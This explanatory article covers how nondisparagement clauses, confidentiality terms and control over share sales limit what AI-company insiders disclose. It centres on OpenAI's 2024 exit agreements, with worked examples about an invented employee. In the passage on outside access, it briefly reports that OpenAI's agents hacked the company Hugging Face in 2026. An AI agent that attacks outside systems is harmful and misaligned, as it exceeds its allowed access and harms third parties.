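# Nondisparagement clauses, confidentiality terms and equity leverage as limits on what AI insiders disclose

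## What can keep a departing AI employee silent?

Companies limit what current and former employees tell outsiders mainly by contract. A nondisparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company. A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a promise not to reveal specified information. Both are common in American business. They became contentious among AI developers in May 2024, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backed away from a policy on departing employees. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars*, the policy made them choose between signing a nondisparagement agreement with no end date and giving up shares they had already earned. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began releasing former employees from its own terms in mid-2024.

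The example of Ruth, an invented employee, illustrates how the contracts work. She spent three years testing models at a private AI company (one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange), and the company has just closed her team.

### The papers Ruth signs

When the company hired her, Ruth signed an employment contract that included a confidentiality agreement (NDA). *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of an NDA: a definition of what counts as confidential, the recipient's duties, exclusions, a duration, and penalties for breach. An employer may ask for one at hiring, during the job or at exit. The paper cites estimates that an NDA definitely or probably covered 57% of American employees in 2017, and that 88% of firms use one for at least some staff. Ruth's covers model designs, customer data and unpublished test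 results, and it continues after she leaves.

Her employer could have included a promise not to criticise the company in the same contract. Some Google DeepMind researchers in Britain found a lifelong promise of this kind in their contracts in autumn 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. More often, employers ask for the promise only when someone leaves.

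Ruth also received an equity grant of 4,000 units, each a share-like claim on the company's value. Under her vesting schedule, a quarter of the units become hers each year for four years, so she leaves with 3,000 vested units and loses the other 1,000. Employees who leave early normally lose their unvested equity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and warned publicly about the race to build AI, gave up his equity to do so. In a clawback, which is much rarer, the company cancels units that have already vested or forces the holder to give them back.

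On her last day, Ruth receives a separation agreement, the contract that sets the terms of her exit. It is called a severance agreement if it pays her for signing. *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*, from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US laws against workplace discrimination, includes a sample. The sample sets the last day of employment and the weeks of severance pay, and it contains a general release. By signing the release, Ruth would waive the legal claims she may have against the company up to the day she signs, including claims over how it treated her or why it dismissed her.

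She can refuse to sign, but her confidentiality duties would still apply because she accepted them three years earlier in another document.

### Three different promises

The separation agreement usually requires more of the employee than the release. In 2020 a Michigan hospital, McLaren Macomb, gave one to eleven employees it was laying off, and all of them signed. They had mostly greeted patients and visitors at a surgery centre, so the agreement was not aimed at people who knew valuable secrets.

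*McLaren Macomb* (McFerran, Kaplan et al., 2023), a National Labor Relations Board ruling, reproduces the clauses. One paragraph made the terms of the agreement confidential, with exceptions for a spouse, for legal and tax advisers, and for courts and agencies that could compel an answer. In the next paragraph, headed "Non-Disclosure", the employee promised never to disclose confidential information learned on the job, and never to make statements "which could disparage or harm the image of Employer" to the hospital's employees or the general public. An employee who broke any of these promises faced a court order, damages and the hospital's legal costs. Because the promises about secrets and criticism share a heading that fits only the one about secrets, it is easy to see why news reports call the whole package an NDA.

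Littler, a law firm that represents employers, described the wording as relatively standard for severance agreements under prior law. The Board nevertheless ruled that employers could not lawfully offer it, because it required employees to give up their statutory right to discuss working conditions and act together over them. That ruling may not last, since the Board's general counsel listed it in August 2026 among the precedents she wants overturned, as National Law Review's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reported.

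Truth is no defence under wording like the hospital's, because an accurate remark can harm an image just as a false one can. In a defamation suit, by contrast, a company generally has to show that the statement was false. Orrick (2013), another law firm, noted that employers generally draft these clauses to bar negative comments made "either as fact or opinion", though some are narrower. IRMI's *nondisparagement clause*, an entry in an insurance glossary, describes the clauses as frequently unlimited in time.

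Suppose that Ruth signs an agreement containing all three promises and then considers three sentences she might say to a reporter.

| Ruth's sentence | Promise not to criticise | Promise not to reveal secrets | Promise not to reveal the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leadership cut corners on testing" | Breach, even if true | No breach, if she gives no confidential detail | No breach |
| "The test found X" | Breach only if X reflects badly on the company | Breach, if the result is confidential | No breach |
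| "I signed something" | No breach | Normally no breach | Depends on the wording |

The first two rows show why lifting a nondisparagement clause is not enough to let an insider speak freely. If the company released Ruth from only that clause, she could publish her opinion of the testing, but she would still have to keep confidential the results that might persuade a sceptic. If she were bound only by the nondisparagement clause, she could publish the results that flatter her former employer but would have to withhold the rest.

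The answer in the last row depends on how the agreement is worded. The hospital's agreement kept its "terms" confidential, so an employee could perhaps have admitted to signing a severance agreement, but not to promising in it never to criticise the hospital. OpenAI's agreement went further, according to the news site Vox. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a passage in which Vox's reporter wrote that merely acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it. Both agreements contained a concealed clause, one whose existence the signer has also promised not to reveal. Such a clause mainly affects how others interpret the signer's silence. If Ruth could tell a reporter "I can't discuss that, I signed a nondisparagement agreement", the reporter would know to discount her silence. With a concealed clause, she has to decline without giving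 the reason, and may look like someone with no complaint.

Some nondisparagement agreements are mutual, so the company also promises not to criticise the departing worker. In Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023), Amy Spurling, who heads an employee-benefits software firm, called this a reasonable request for a departing worker to make. A mutual agreement protects Ruth's reputation with her next employer, but it doesn't help a member of the public who wants to know about the tests, and may leave that person with less information because neither side will criticise the other.

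### What the company pays for the signature

In an ordinary deal, Ruth's company offers her $60,000 she would not otherwise have received, about two months' pay in this example, in exchange for the release and the promises. Spurling told Fortune that she had never seen a release agreement without a nondisparagement clause. She advised anyone below management to sign and take the money unless the agreement contained a red flag such as a non-compete clause.

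Employers have reasons other than hiding wrongdoing for wanting these terms. Defending even a weak claim in court costs money. A company that answers a former employee's public account of a dismissal may expose itself to a lawsuit or reveal private facts about other staff. If the terms are secret, the next person to leave cannot cite them when negotiating.

Companies don't often sue over a breach. Omar Ochoa, a plaintiffs' lawyer, told Fortune that monitoring former employees and taking violators to court usually costs too much, so the agreement serves mainly as a deterrent. Companies are more likely to enforce an agreement against executives, or when the breach is severe or the sums are large. A rank-and-file employee who signs an ordinary severance agreement therefore runs a small risk of being sued, but she has to judge that risk herself and bears the consequences if she is wrong.

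A contract of this kind needs consideration, which the EEOC defines as "something of value to which a person is not already entitled", given in exchange for doing or not doing something. Holiday pay already earned and pension benefits the employee already has do not count. When workers aged 40 or over waive age-discrimination claims, federal law also gives them at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven days to revoke their signature.

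The same reasoning explains why people normally regard vested equity as already paid. Ruth took part of her compensation in units instead of salary, did the work, and met the schedule. Offering to let her keep the 3,000 units if she signs is much like offering to let her keep last year's wages. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took this view in May 2024, saying "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" in a statement that Pixel Envy reproduced.

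Equity that has not yet vested can be a legitimate part of an exit bargain. In a sample contract from Gavel, which sells software for drafting legal documents, a stock award vests only if the employee signs a release with mutual nondisparagement provisions. Ruth's company could offer to vest her last 1,000 units early if she signed, so she would get something new in exchange for her silence.

The case is harder when a grant attaches conditions to units even after they vest. The company can then reply that Ruth never owned them outright, because the papers she accepted at hiring already required a signature at exit. The strength of that reply depends on what those papers disclosed. A commenter under *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a forum post, argued that contract law generally does not permit surprises, and that telling someone to expect a general release does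 not warn her of a lifelong ban on criticism. The commenter was reasoning from general principles and had not seen the contracts or researched California law, so a court might hear this argument, but it does not settle the question.

At an assumed price of $300 a unit, Ruth's vested units are worth $900,000, fifteen times her severance offer. She gives up two months' pay if she refuses the ordinary bargain, but if her vested units are also at stake, refusing could cost her nearly half of her total earnings over three years, including salary.

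### Why vested units may be worth little for now

Ruth cannot yet spend any of that $900,000. Her units don't trade on a stock exchange, and the company's rules restrict private sales. The traditional restriction, according to Founders Circle, an investment firm that buys employees' shares, is a right of first refusal. When an employee finds a buyer and agrees on a price, the company may buy the shares at that price instead. Founders Circle often advises companies to adopt much broader restrictions that give the board control of transfers.

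Until the company goes public or another company buys it, equity holders mostly depend on tender offers to sell. Morgan Stanley's *Helping Employees Navigate Some Financial Implications of a Tender Offer* explains that these let holders of private shares sell some or all of them to the company or to outside investors at a preset price. The company decides who is eligible, and those holders have a fixed period, typically 20 business days, to choose. Carlton Fields' *Structuring an Employee Tender Offer Program* notes that if existing rules would block the transfers, the company must obtain waivers before the offer begins.

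In *AI liquidity*, Wilson (2026) put the total cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at US$14 billion. For someone in Ruth's position, the right to take part in the next share sale can matter nearly as much as ownership. Equity leverage means using control over someone's shares, or over their sale, to influence what that person signs or says. It does not require a clawback, or even an explicit threat, if a former employee believes that criticism could exclude her from the next tender.

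### What outsiders lose

AI developers publish safety commitments, such as testing models before release or admitting outside evaluators. The public can read these commitments and the reports that follow, but usually only people who were there know whether managers shortened a test to meet a launch date or overruled the people who ran it.

Outside access narrows this gap but does not close it. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Some weeks later it dismissed three employees from its safety teams, two of whom had helped investigate the hack. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three called the grounds a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out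 about safety or working with outside researchers. They also feared that it would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied this and said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The messages and records that might settle the dispute are inside the company, and anyone who quotes them risks being accused of breaking the same rules.

Contract terms hold back bad news more than good, since no clause stops Ruth from praising her former employer. The best measurements of this effect come from ordinary workplaces. In *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied employer reviews on Glassdoor after California, New Jersey and Illinois barred firms from using NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct. Average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly among firms that already rated poorly, according to the Upjohn Institute's summary of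 the study, *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026). Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and reviewers wrote about 8% more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, similarly found that firms affected by such laws drew more press coverage and that the articles became more negative.

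These results concern harassment, discrimination and other misconduct, and the Glassdoor reviewers could stay anonymous. A rushed safety test may break no law, and the company could identify any of the perhaps dozen people who know of it. So the studies are good evidence that such clauses hold back bad news, but a poor guide to how much they hold back at an AI developer. deHaan and colleagues argue that as NDAs spread, job seekers can infer less about an employer from a lack of negative information.

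The same difficulty arose with an open letter that current and former AI employees published in June 2024. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found its allegations thin. In the accompanying press coverage, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the organisers, made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The letter suggested that it lacked detail partly because its signers had agreements with their employers that forbade them to say more.

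## What did OpenAI's exit papers demand, and what was threatened?

On 17 May 2024, Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that she had seen an exit agreement barring people from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity. This was a possible explanation for why hardly any former staff would talk about the company. Outsiders had been wondering about that since two leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI systems far more capable than people under control, had resigned days earlier. One of them, Jan Leike, at first announced only "I resigned". On 22 May, Vox published company documents, emails to departing employees and the names of the executives who had signed.

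### What the employee promised

The exit document, which OpenAI's staff called a "General Release and Separation Agreement", went well beyond an ordinary release's waiver of legal claims. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces several of its clauses. In one, the employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". On a plain reading, this covered even true criticism, as the Michigan hospital's wording did.

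The clause also barred the employee from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers, investors and others, though the scope of this restriction is disputed. The post interpreted it as prohibiting almost anything that might make the company less valuable, which would be a strange obligation for someone who later regulates or tests AI systems. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed one of the agreements, thought this was a misreading and that OpenAI only wanted to stop people from taking its business relationships with them. His reading fits the list of relationships better, and the post's writers accepted that he might be right. The ban on disparagement is in a separate sentence, so it applies under either reading.

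The employee also promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Piper wrote that merely acknowledging the agreement was a violation, but the sentence quoted in the post covers the terms and any settlement sum, which a court might have distinguished from the fact of having signed. One signer, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, commented under the post that even after the company lifted the ban on criticism, they asked its human resources staff for permission before mentioning that the ban had existed.

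A signer who broke these promises would be liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The quoted clause sets no upper limit, so a former researcher whose blog post drove away an investor could in principle owe more than she owned, though OpenAI would have to prove that the post caused the loss.

### Sixty days to keep the units, seven to sign

The threat to departing employees' equity came from a condition in grant agreements they had accepted much earlier. OpenAI's staff held units in a holding company under Unit Grant Agreements with either Aestas Management Company, LLC or Aestas, LLC. In an exit letter, OpenAI cited section 4 of those agreements and told the departing employee that "you are required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units.

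In practice, some people had much less than 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative answered that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". When a second employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied by email that not signing "could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Under the grant papers, an employee who missed the seven-day deadline might still have had 53 days to sign a release, but OpenAI would have had to accept it.

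The representative's "everyone" was too broad. One commenter under the LessWrong post had left before any equity vested, so OpenAI had none to threaten. The ban on criticism also predates the threat to equity. The commenter from 2017 had signed an exit agreement that included the ban but didn't mention equity, because OpenAI was then purely a non-profit and issued none.

The agreement also had to name something the employee received in return, which in an ordinary severance deal is money. Vox found that the stated "consideration" in OpenAI's agreement was equity the employee had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

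### What the holding company could do

OpenAI's authority to cancel units came partly from the holding company's papers, dated 10 April 2023. Among them, the agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023) opens with a notice that the company exists to advance OpenAI's mission of ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The notice places this duty above any obligation to make a profit.

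According to Vox, the papers said that former employees who failed to sign a general release within 60 days would lose their vested units. The company could also reduce any dismissed employee's vested holding to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". It could also decide who took part in share sales.

The clause on dismissed staff is in one respect harsher than the other cancellation clause. Someone who resigned could protect her units by signing. As Vox describes it, OpenAI's discretion over dismissed employees did not depend on whether they had signed, so someone it fired could sign everything and still lose all her units. Current employees also had some reason to worry, because the company could bring any of them under the clause by firing them. There is no sign that OpenAI ever used the power in this way, but a source close to the company complained to Vox's reporter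 that papers meant to put the mission first had created "multiple ways to retaliate" against departing critics.

### Who signed, and what they knew

The documents carried the signatures of four people, as Vox reported.

| Document | What it meant for vested units | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Exit letter | Sign a release within 60 days or lose them | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people |
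| Exit agreement | Named them as the return for the employee's promises | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
| Holding company's papers, 10 April 2023 | Gave the company power to cancel them | Sam Altman, chief executive, whose signature appears three times |

OpenAI's first public response came after Piper's article appeared. A spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told her they understood this to be a change of policy. When she raised this with the spokesperson, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

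Altman posted an apology the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity, but conceded that its exit documents had contained a provision on cancelling it, and wrote: "i did not know this was happening and i should have". In a message to staff that reached Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "the team did catch this" about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay. The 2019 date is consistent with the 2017 employee's recollection that their papers had no such provision.

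The claim that OpenAI never carried out the threat may well be true, since nothing in the leaked documents shows that it cancelled anyone's units. But that hardly matters to someone who believed the threat and signed, because OpenAI then had no reason to cancel hers.

Altman's claim that he didn't know about the clauses is harder to assess. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that he did know, but his signatures show only that he had authority over the holding company's papers and approved them. He could have signed without reading the clauses because he trusted the lawyers. The 2023 agreement was also "amended and restated", meaning that it replaced an earlier version. If Kwon was right that the provision dated from 2019, the lawyers may have carried it over from the older text, and nobody would have needed to point it out to Altman. But Vox counted multiple passages giving the company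 this kind of power, and a careful reader would have been unlikely to miss them all. When asked how the clauses could have been included without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer, and Kwon sent an apology for the distress caused.

Kwon's position is more awkward because the letter with his name at the bottom stated the threat plainly to the person who stood to lose the units. He may have approved a template once and never looked at it again. Even so, it is odd to say the team "caught" the provision in spring 2024, when company representatives were citing it to departing employees that same spring. Vox does not give exact dates for the emails, so it is unclear whether OpenAI kept issuing the warning after Kwon's team noticed the problem.

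In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew about the agreements and how involved he was in them (declaration quoted in Goldman (2025), *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Markov concluded that Altman was probably misleading staff about other things too, including how seriously OpenAI took its charter, in which it promised to put safety and the benefit of humanity first.

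According to Futurism, Markov based his allegation on the fact that Altman had denied all knowledge of the clause at a company-wide meeting, and the documents with Altman's signature came out immediately afterwards. Markov can therefore speak to what Altman told employees, but he seems to have inferred what Altman knew from the same signatures as everyone else. He also had conflicting interests. He had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegation. The judge later refused to accept the former employees' brief, on the ground that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before her.

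The documents show that OpenAI used the threat, that people handling exits understood it, and that senior executives had signed the papers it was based on. They don't show whether Altman had read the clauses or knew how his staff were using them, though he has said he should have known.

### The researcher who refused

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped organise the open letter of June 2024, left OpenAI without signing the exit papers. He explained publicly that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a statement that would have been risky for a former employee who had signed.

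A LessWrong user called simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should reward Kokotajlo for refusing, and another user asked Kokotajlo how much he had given up. He replied that he did not know how to value the equity, but that it would probably have been at least 85% of his family's net worth. He added that his family was doing fine and that nobody should worry about them.

In the same discussion, he corrected the impression that he could now speak freely. He had signed something when he joined, and those confidentiality obligations still applied. Refusing the exit agreement had only kept him from taking on new ones. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company later, but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention.

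Kokotajlo appears to have kept his units in the end, although Piper reported on 17 May that he had had to surrender them. In its statement of 22 May, OpenAI promised never to take away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which describes his case. simeon_c later wrote that the reporting had pushed OpenAI to give the units back, but this is a single forum user's claim. OpenAI insisted that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. That and Piper's report can both be accurate if the company told Kokotajlo he would lose his units and then backed down before cancelling them.

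His refusal therefore looked costly when he made it, though he may have lost little in the end. He had only the exit papers to go by at the time, and OpenAI had not yet promised anything.

### Could OpenAI have enforced the promise?

Many people who read about the agreement in May 2024 asked whether it was legal. The main argument against it is that OpenAI gave no real consideration for the employee's promise. If she already owned her vested units, letting her keep them gave her nothing new, so her promise isn't binding.

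OpenAI could have answered that the condition in the grant papers let it cancel her units, and that it did give her something when she left by giving up that right.

That answer supports a narrower demand than the one OpenAI made. According to the exit letter, the grant papers required "a release of claims agreement". An employee reading those words would expect to waive her right to sue, but would have no reason to expect a lifelong ban on criticism, a secrecy clause and a clause on interference with the company's business. If OpenAI could put any terms it liked into the document and still call it a release, she could never know what she would have to accept in exchange for units she had supposedly earned. She might have tried signing only a waiver of claims and insisting she had met the condition.

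The lawyer whose forum comment objected to surprises in contracts allowed two exceptions. The hiring papers might define "general release" more broadly than lawyers usually do, in which case an employee who signed them would generally be bound by that definition. Or OpenAI might offer something new, such as a promise not to criticise the employee. Some agreements did include mutual promises of that kind, since OpenAI excluded them when it released other former staff from their nondisparagement terms in May 2024. Those agreements would be harder to challenge for lack of consideration than the one-sided version.

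OpenAI threatened to sue signers who criticised it and to cancel the units of anyone who refused to sign. The argument about consideration addresses the first threat. To carry out the second, the company would have relied on the grant papers, and a court could have struck down the ban on criticism while still upholding the rule that departing employees must waive their claims within 60 days. An employee who signed nothing was therefore taking a bigger legal risk than one who offered to sign a release of claims without the ban on criticism.

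There is little legal opinion on how a court would have ruled. A former OpenAI employee who later worked at METR wrote in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that, according to more recent legal advice, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. This carries more weight than the forum lawyer's view because the advice went to someone who had signed, but the commenter gave only its conclusion. OpenAI dropped the threat within a week of Piper's first report, apparently before anyone had tested it in court.

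### Why people signed anyway

Vox reported that most former employees gave in and signed. This isn't surprising even if the clause was legally weak, because anyone thinking of refusing had to consider what would happen if it turned out to be enforceable.

Ruth, from the earlier example, has vested units worth $900,000. Suppose she thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that a court would let the company cancel them. If the company does cancel them, she has to sue to get them back, which costs her $100,000 whether she wins or loses. Her expected loss is then a fifth of $900,000 plus the legal costs, or $280,000. If she also thinks there is only an even chance that the company would cancel them, her expected loss falls to $140,000. These numbers are invented, but even with quite optimistic assumptions, her expected loss is more than twice the severance payment in her original offer. She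 can avoid that loss by signing, but she would give up the freedom to say things she may not have thought of yet, and even Kokotajlo did not know what he would want to say.

An average loss also understates the problem for anyone who can't spread the risk. At OpenAI, equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay. A one-in-five chance of losing most of one's savings may be more frightening than a certain loss of $180,000 would be to a richer person.

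The deadline made it harder to find out how weak the clause was. Ruth had a week to find an employment lawyer who understood an unusual form of equity, get hold of grant papers she might have signed years earlier, and get an opinion. She couldn't easily ask former employees, one of whom might already have paid for the advice she needed, because they had promised to keep the terms secret. As far as she could tell from the company's emails, everyone signed and her case was ordinary.

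Once she had signed, the legal doubts about the clause would help her little unless she was willing to criticise the company and learn from its reaction whether the clause held. One participant in the LessWrong discussion observed that even a lawsuit the former employee would probably win is a serious risk and expense.

Not everyone who signed felt silenced. The former employee at METR recalled assuming that the agreement could not cover reasonable or factual criticism, because it seemed absurd that OpenAI would sue over a true statement. Fear of financial penalties had never affected this person's decisions, but the agreement probably had some influence because they wanted to be known as someone who honours what they sign, so that AI companies would trust them with confidential information. Hilton thought that enforcing one of the agreements would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, and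 that their effect therefore depended on how constrained each person felt. He wrote that some might have felt strongly constrained, while others might never have noticed the clause.

These accounts come from people willing to discuss the agreement publicly within weeks of its exposure, so they probably underrepresent those who feared it most. Still, they show that the effect on speech varied widely between signers, and that a clause can influence a conscientious person who has no fear of a lawsuit.

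A few people held out long enough to get advice. One declined the first agreement OpenAI sent him and consulted a lawyer. The next documents, which Vox also reviewed, no longer relied on the threat of cancelling his units. Instead, the company told him he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed.

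## How could control over share sales deter criticism?

If the man refused to sign the second set of papers that Vox reviewed, he would keep every unit he had earned but might have nobody to sell them to.

Threatening to leave someone out of a share sale was easier to defend than threatening to cancel their vested units, because cancellation looks like taking back wages. Exclusion looks more like not inviting someone, and a private company usually has no duty to hold sales at all.

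Calling the employee eligible for the next tender may also have answered the objection that OpenAI gave her nothing in return for her promises, since a place in the tender is arguably something new. But if OpenAI normally let everyone with vested units sell, she could argue that access came with the units. And if the company kept full discretion over who took part, it had promised her little by calling her eligible.

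### Why holders depend on the company's sales

A former employee whom OpenAI leaves out of a tender can't sell her equity to another buyer without the company's written consent. In a public notice about unauthorised share sales, OpenAI (2025) states that this rule applies to all direct and indirect transfers. It covers pledges, so she also needs consent to offer her units as security for a loan. It also covers forward contracts, in which a holder typically takes money now and promises to hand over the shares later, and sales through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), companies set up to hold an investment for others. OpenAI treats any transfer made without consent as void and tells buyers that it will have "no economic value" for them.

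OpenAI's notice reasonably warns the public about firms that market dubious stakes in the company, but its rule against unauthorised transfers also stops a holder who is excluded from tenders from selling elsewhere without permission. The rule limits the protection she gets from OpenAI's promise, made in May 2024 in a statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, never to take away vested equity. That promise concerned ownership and gave her no right to sell. It may not fully protect ownership either, because the later notice warns that an unauthorised transfer "may result in the invalidation of the underlying equity". Criticism would not trigger that rule, but a holder with a large tax bill and no access to tenders might be tempted to break it.

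Anthropic had similar powers while it was private. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said publicly that any sale of its stock without board approval was void, and that it did not allow special purpose vehicles to acquire its stock. Private companies commonly restrict transfers, so these rules are not evidence that either company wanted to silence anyone. OpenAI's case was unusual because the company had told departing staff that they could take part in share sales only if they signed an agreement that barred criticism.

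### The rules before June 2024

Two CNBC reports in June 2024 made OpenAI's rules for share sales public. The first covered former employees' worries about the company's control over their money. Later that month, *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* quoted from a document that OpenAI had sent to equity holders.

OpenAI had held three rounds of share sales between 2021 and 2024. The last valued the company at $86 billion and closed in February 2024, after being delayed from the previous year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024). Even a holder in good standing could therefore wait a long time to sell, without being sure when the next chance would come.

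OpenAI's former employees had worse terms for selling shares than its current employees. They typically sold months later, and in at least two rounds they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. OpenAI excluded people who had gone to competitors from its official offers and dealt with them through a separate channel. It could also decide who was eligible to sell.

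The lower limit for former employees mattered a good deal to anyone with a large holding. A current employee with $5 million in units could have sold them all in one round. If she resigned first, she would have needed three rounds at $2 million each, and OpenAI had taken about three years to hold three rounds. Until she sold the last of her units, she would have had something to lose if the company came to see her as an enemy.

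OpenAI's papers also allowed it to buy holders out against their will. It could redeem someone's interest "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion" for cash equal to the fair market value. Grants had carried a declared value of $0. A unit that entitles its holder only to future growth can be worth nothing on the day she receives it, but the zero still gave holders a reason to worry about how OpenAI would calculate the value in a buyout.

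A forced sale could also have cost her a lot of money even at a fair price. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of a 2026 share sale, nearly ten times the February 2024 figure. The value of each unit rose by less because the company had issued new shares. Someone bought out at the February 2024 price would have missed all of that increase.

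In response to the first CNBC report, OpenAI said it had offered all eligible holders the same price in each round. But the complaints were mostly about who was eligible, how much they could sell, and when.

A company can have ordinary business reasons for ranking sellers this way. Outside investors agree to buy only a certain amount, so if everyone wants to sell, some people won't be able to. A company that needs to keep its researchers will tend to put current staff first, because the chance to sell shares is part of what it offers them. It may also hesitate to send a competitor's employees the financial information that accompanies an offer. These reasons can explain the different limits and perhaps the separate channel, but not why a former employee's place in a sale should depend on her promise not to criticise the company.

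### What a small risk of exclusion costs

The power could deter criticism even if nobody used it. Suppose the paper value of the units held by Ruth, the former model tester, has risen to $5 million. If she lost access to tender offers, the units would be worth 60% less to her, because she could not use them to buy a house or spread her savings across other investments, and she would not know how long this would last. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would exclude her if she criticised it in public.

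The expected cost of criticism is then 10% of 60% of $5 million, or $300,000. This is five times the severance payment in her original offer. Both percentages are guesses, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Loss of value if Ruth can't sell | 2% chance of exclusion | 10% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $20,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| 60% | $60,000 | $300,000 | $750,000 |

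The 60% figure is probably too high for someone who expects the company to go public soon, since she would only have to wait. It may be too low for someone who has debts to pay now or doubts that the company will last. Even the lowest cost in the table is $20,000, which is a lot to lose for publishing a blog post. Ruth would bear that cost herself, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

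Ruth can be deterred without ever seeing the company exclude anybody from a share sale, as long as she knows that it can and that it once warned departing staff that it would. A long record of sales without exclusions should lower her estimate of the risk, but only slightly, because there would also be no exclusions if the threat had kept critics quiet.

This cost doesn't depend on whether Ruth has signed anything. A former employee who refused the exit papers, or was later released from them, can speak without breaking a contract, but she still needs the company's consent to sell her units. A lawyer can read a nondisparagement clause and a court can strike it down, whereas a company may not have to give any reason for leaving her off a list of sellers. She would then find it hard to prove that the company excluded her because of something she said.

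The threat is limited because a company that excluded a well-known critic from share sales would risk bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, and would worry its remaining staff, who expect to leave one day too. After reports that OpenAI could claw back vested equity, current and former employees told CNBC of growing concern about whether they could sell their shares. OpenAI competes for staff with companies that also pay in shares, so it had a commercial reason to reassure them.

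### What OpenAI changed, and what it left open

OpenAI tried to do so in June 2024 with the document that CNBC obtained, which it distributed through its equity administration software. All sellers would now have "the same sales limit", whether current or former employees or advisers. Former employees who worked for competitors could take part in the official offers on the same terms as other former employees.

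OpenAI also said it would not enforce any provision in employee equity documents that required redemption at fair market value, and that it would revise the documents accordingly. The revision matters because a company can reverse a policy of not enforcing a clause more easily than it can put the clause back into a contract.

Current employees kept priority if holders wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. In that case, OpenAI would reduce the amount that former employees could sell. The rule is fairly common-sense, but it means equal limits guarantee equal treatment only when investors buy all the shares on offer.

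The document didn't settle the future of donation rounds, in which OpenAI had let current employees give some of their vested equity to charity, potentially reducing their taxes. In messages CNBC had seen earlier that month, the company said future rounds were not guaranteed and would likely be for "active employees only." For someone who meant to give most of her equity away, exclusion from these rounds could matter as much as exclusion from a tender.

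The new rules treated former staff who worked for competitors the same as other former staff. But CNBC's account of the rules includes no promise that OpenAI would never exclude an individual from share sales for criticising it or for refusing to sign its exit papers. US senators later questioned the company on this subject. Someone in Ruth's position could reasonably have lowered her estimate of the risk after reading the document, but she would have had less reason to lower it to zero.

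### The sales since the reversal

OpenAI first applied the new rules on a large scale in late 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion in shares at $210 each. Roughly 400 current and former employees could take part, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024). Their equity had to be more than two years old, and each could sell up to $10 million.

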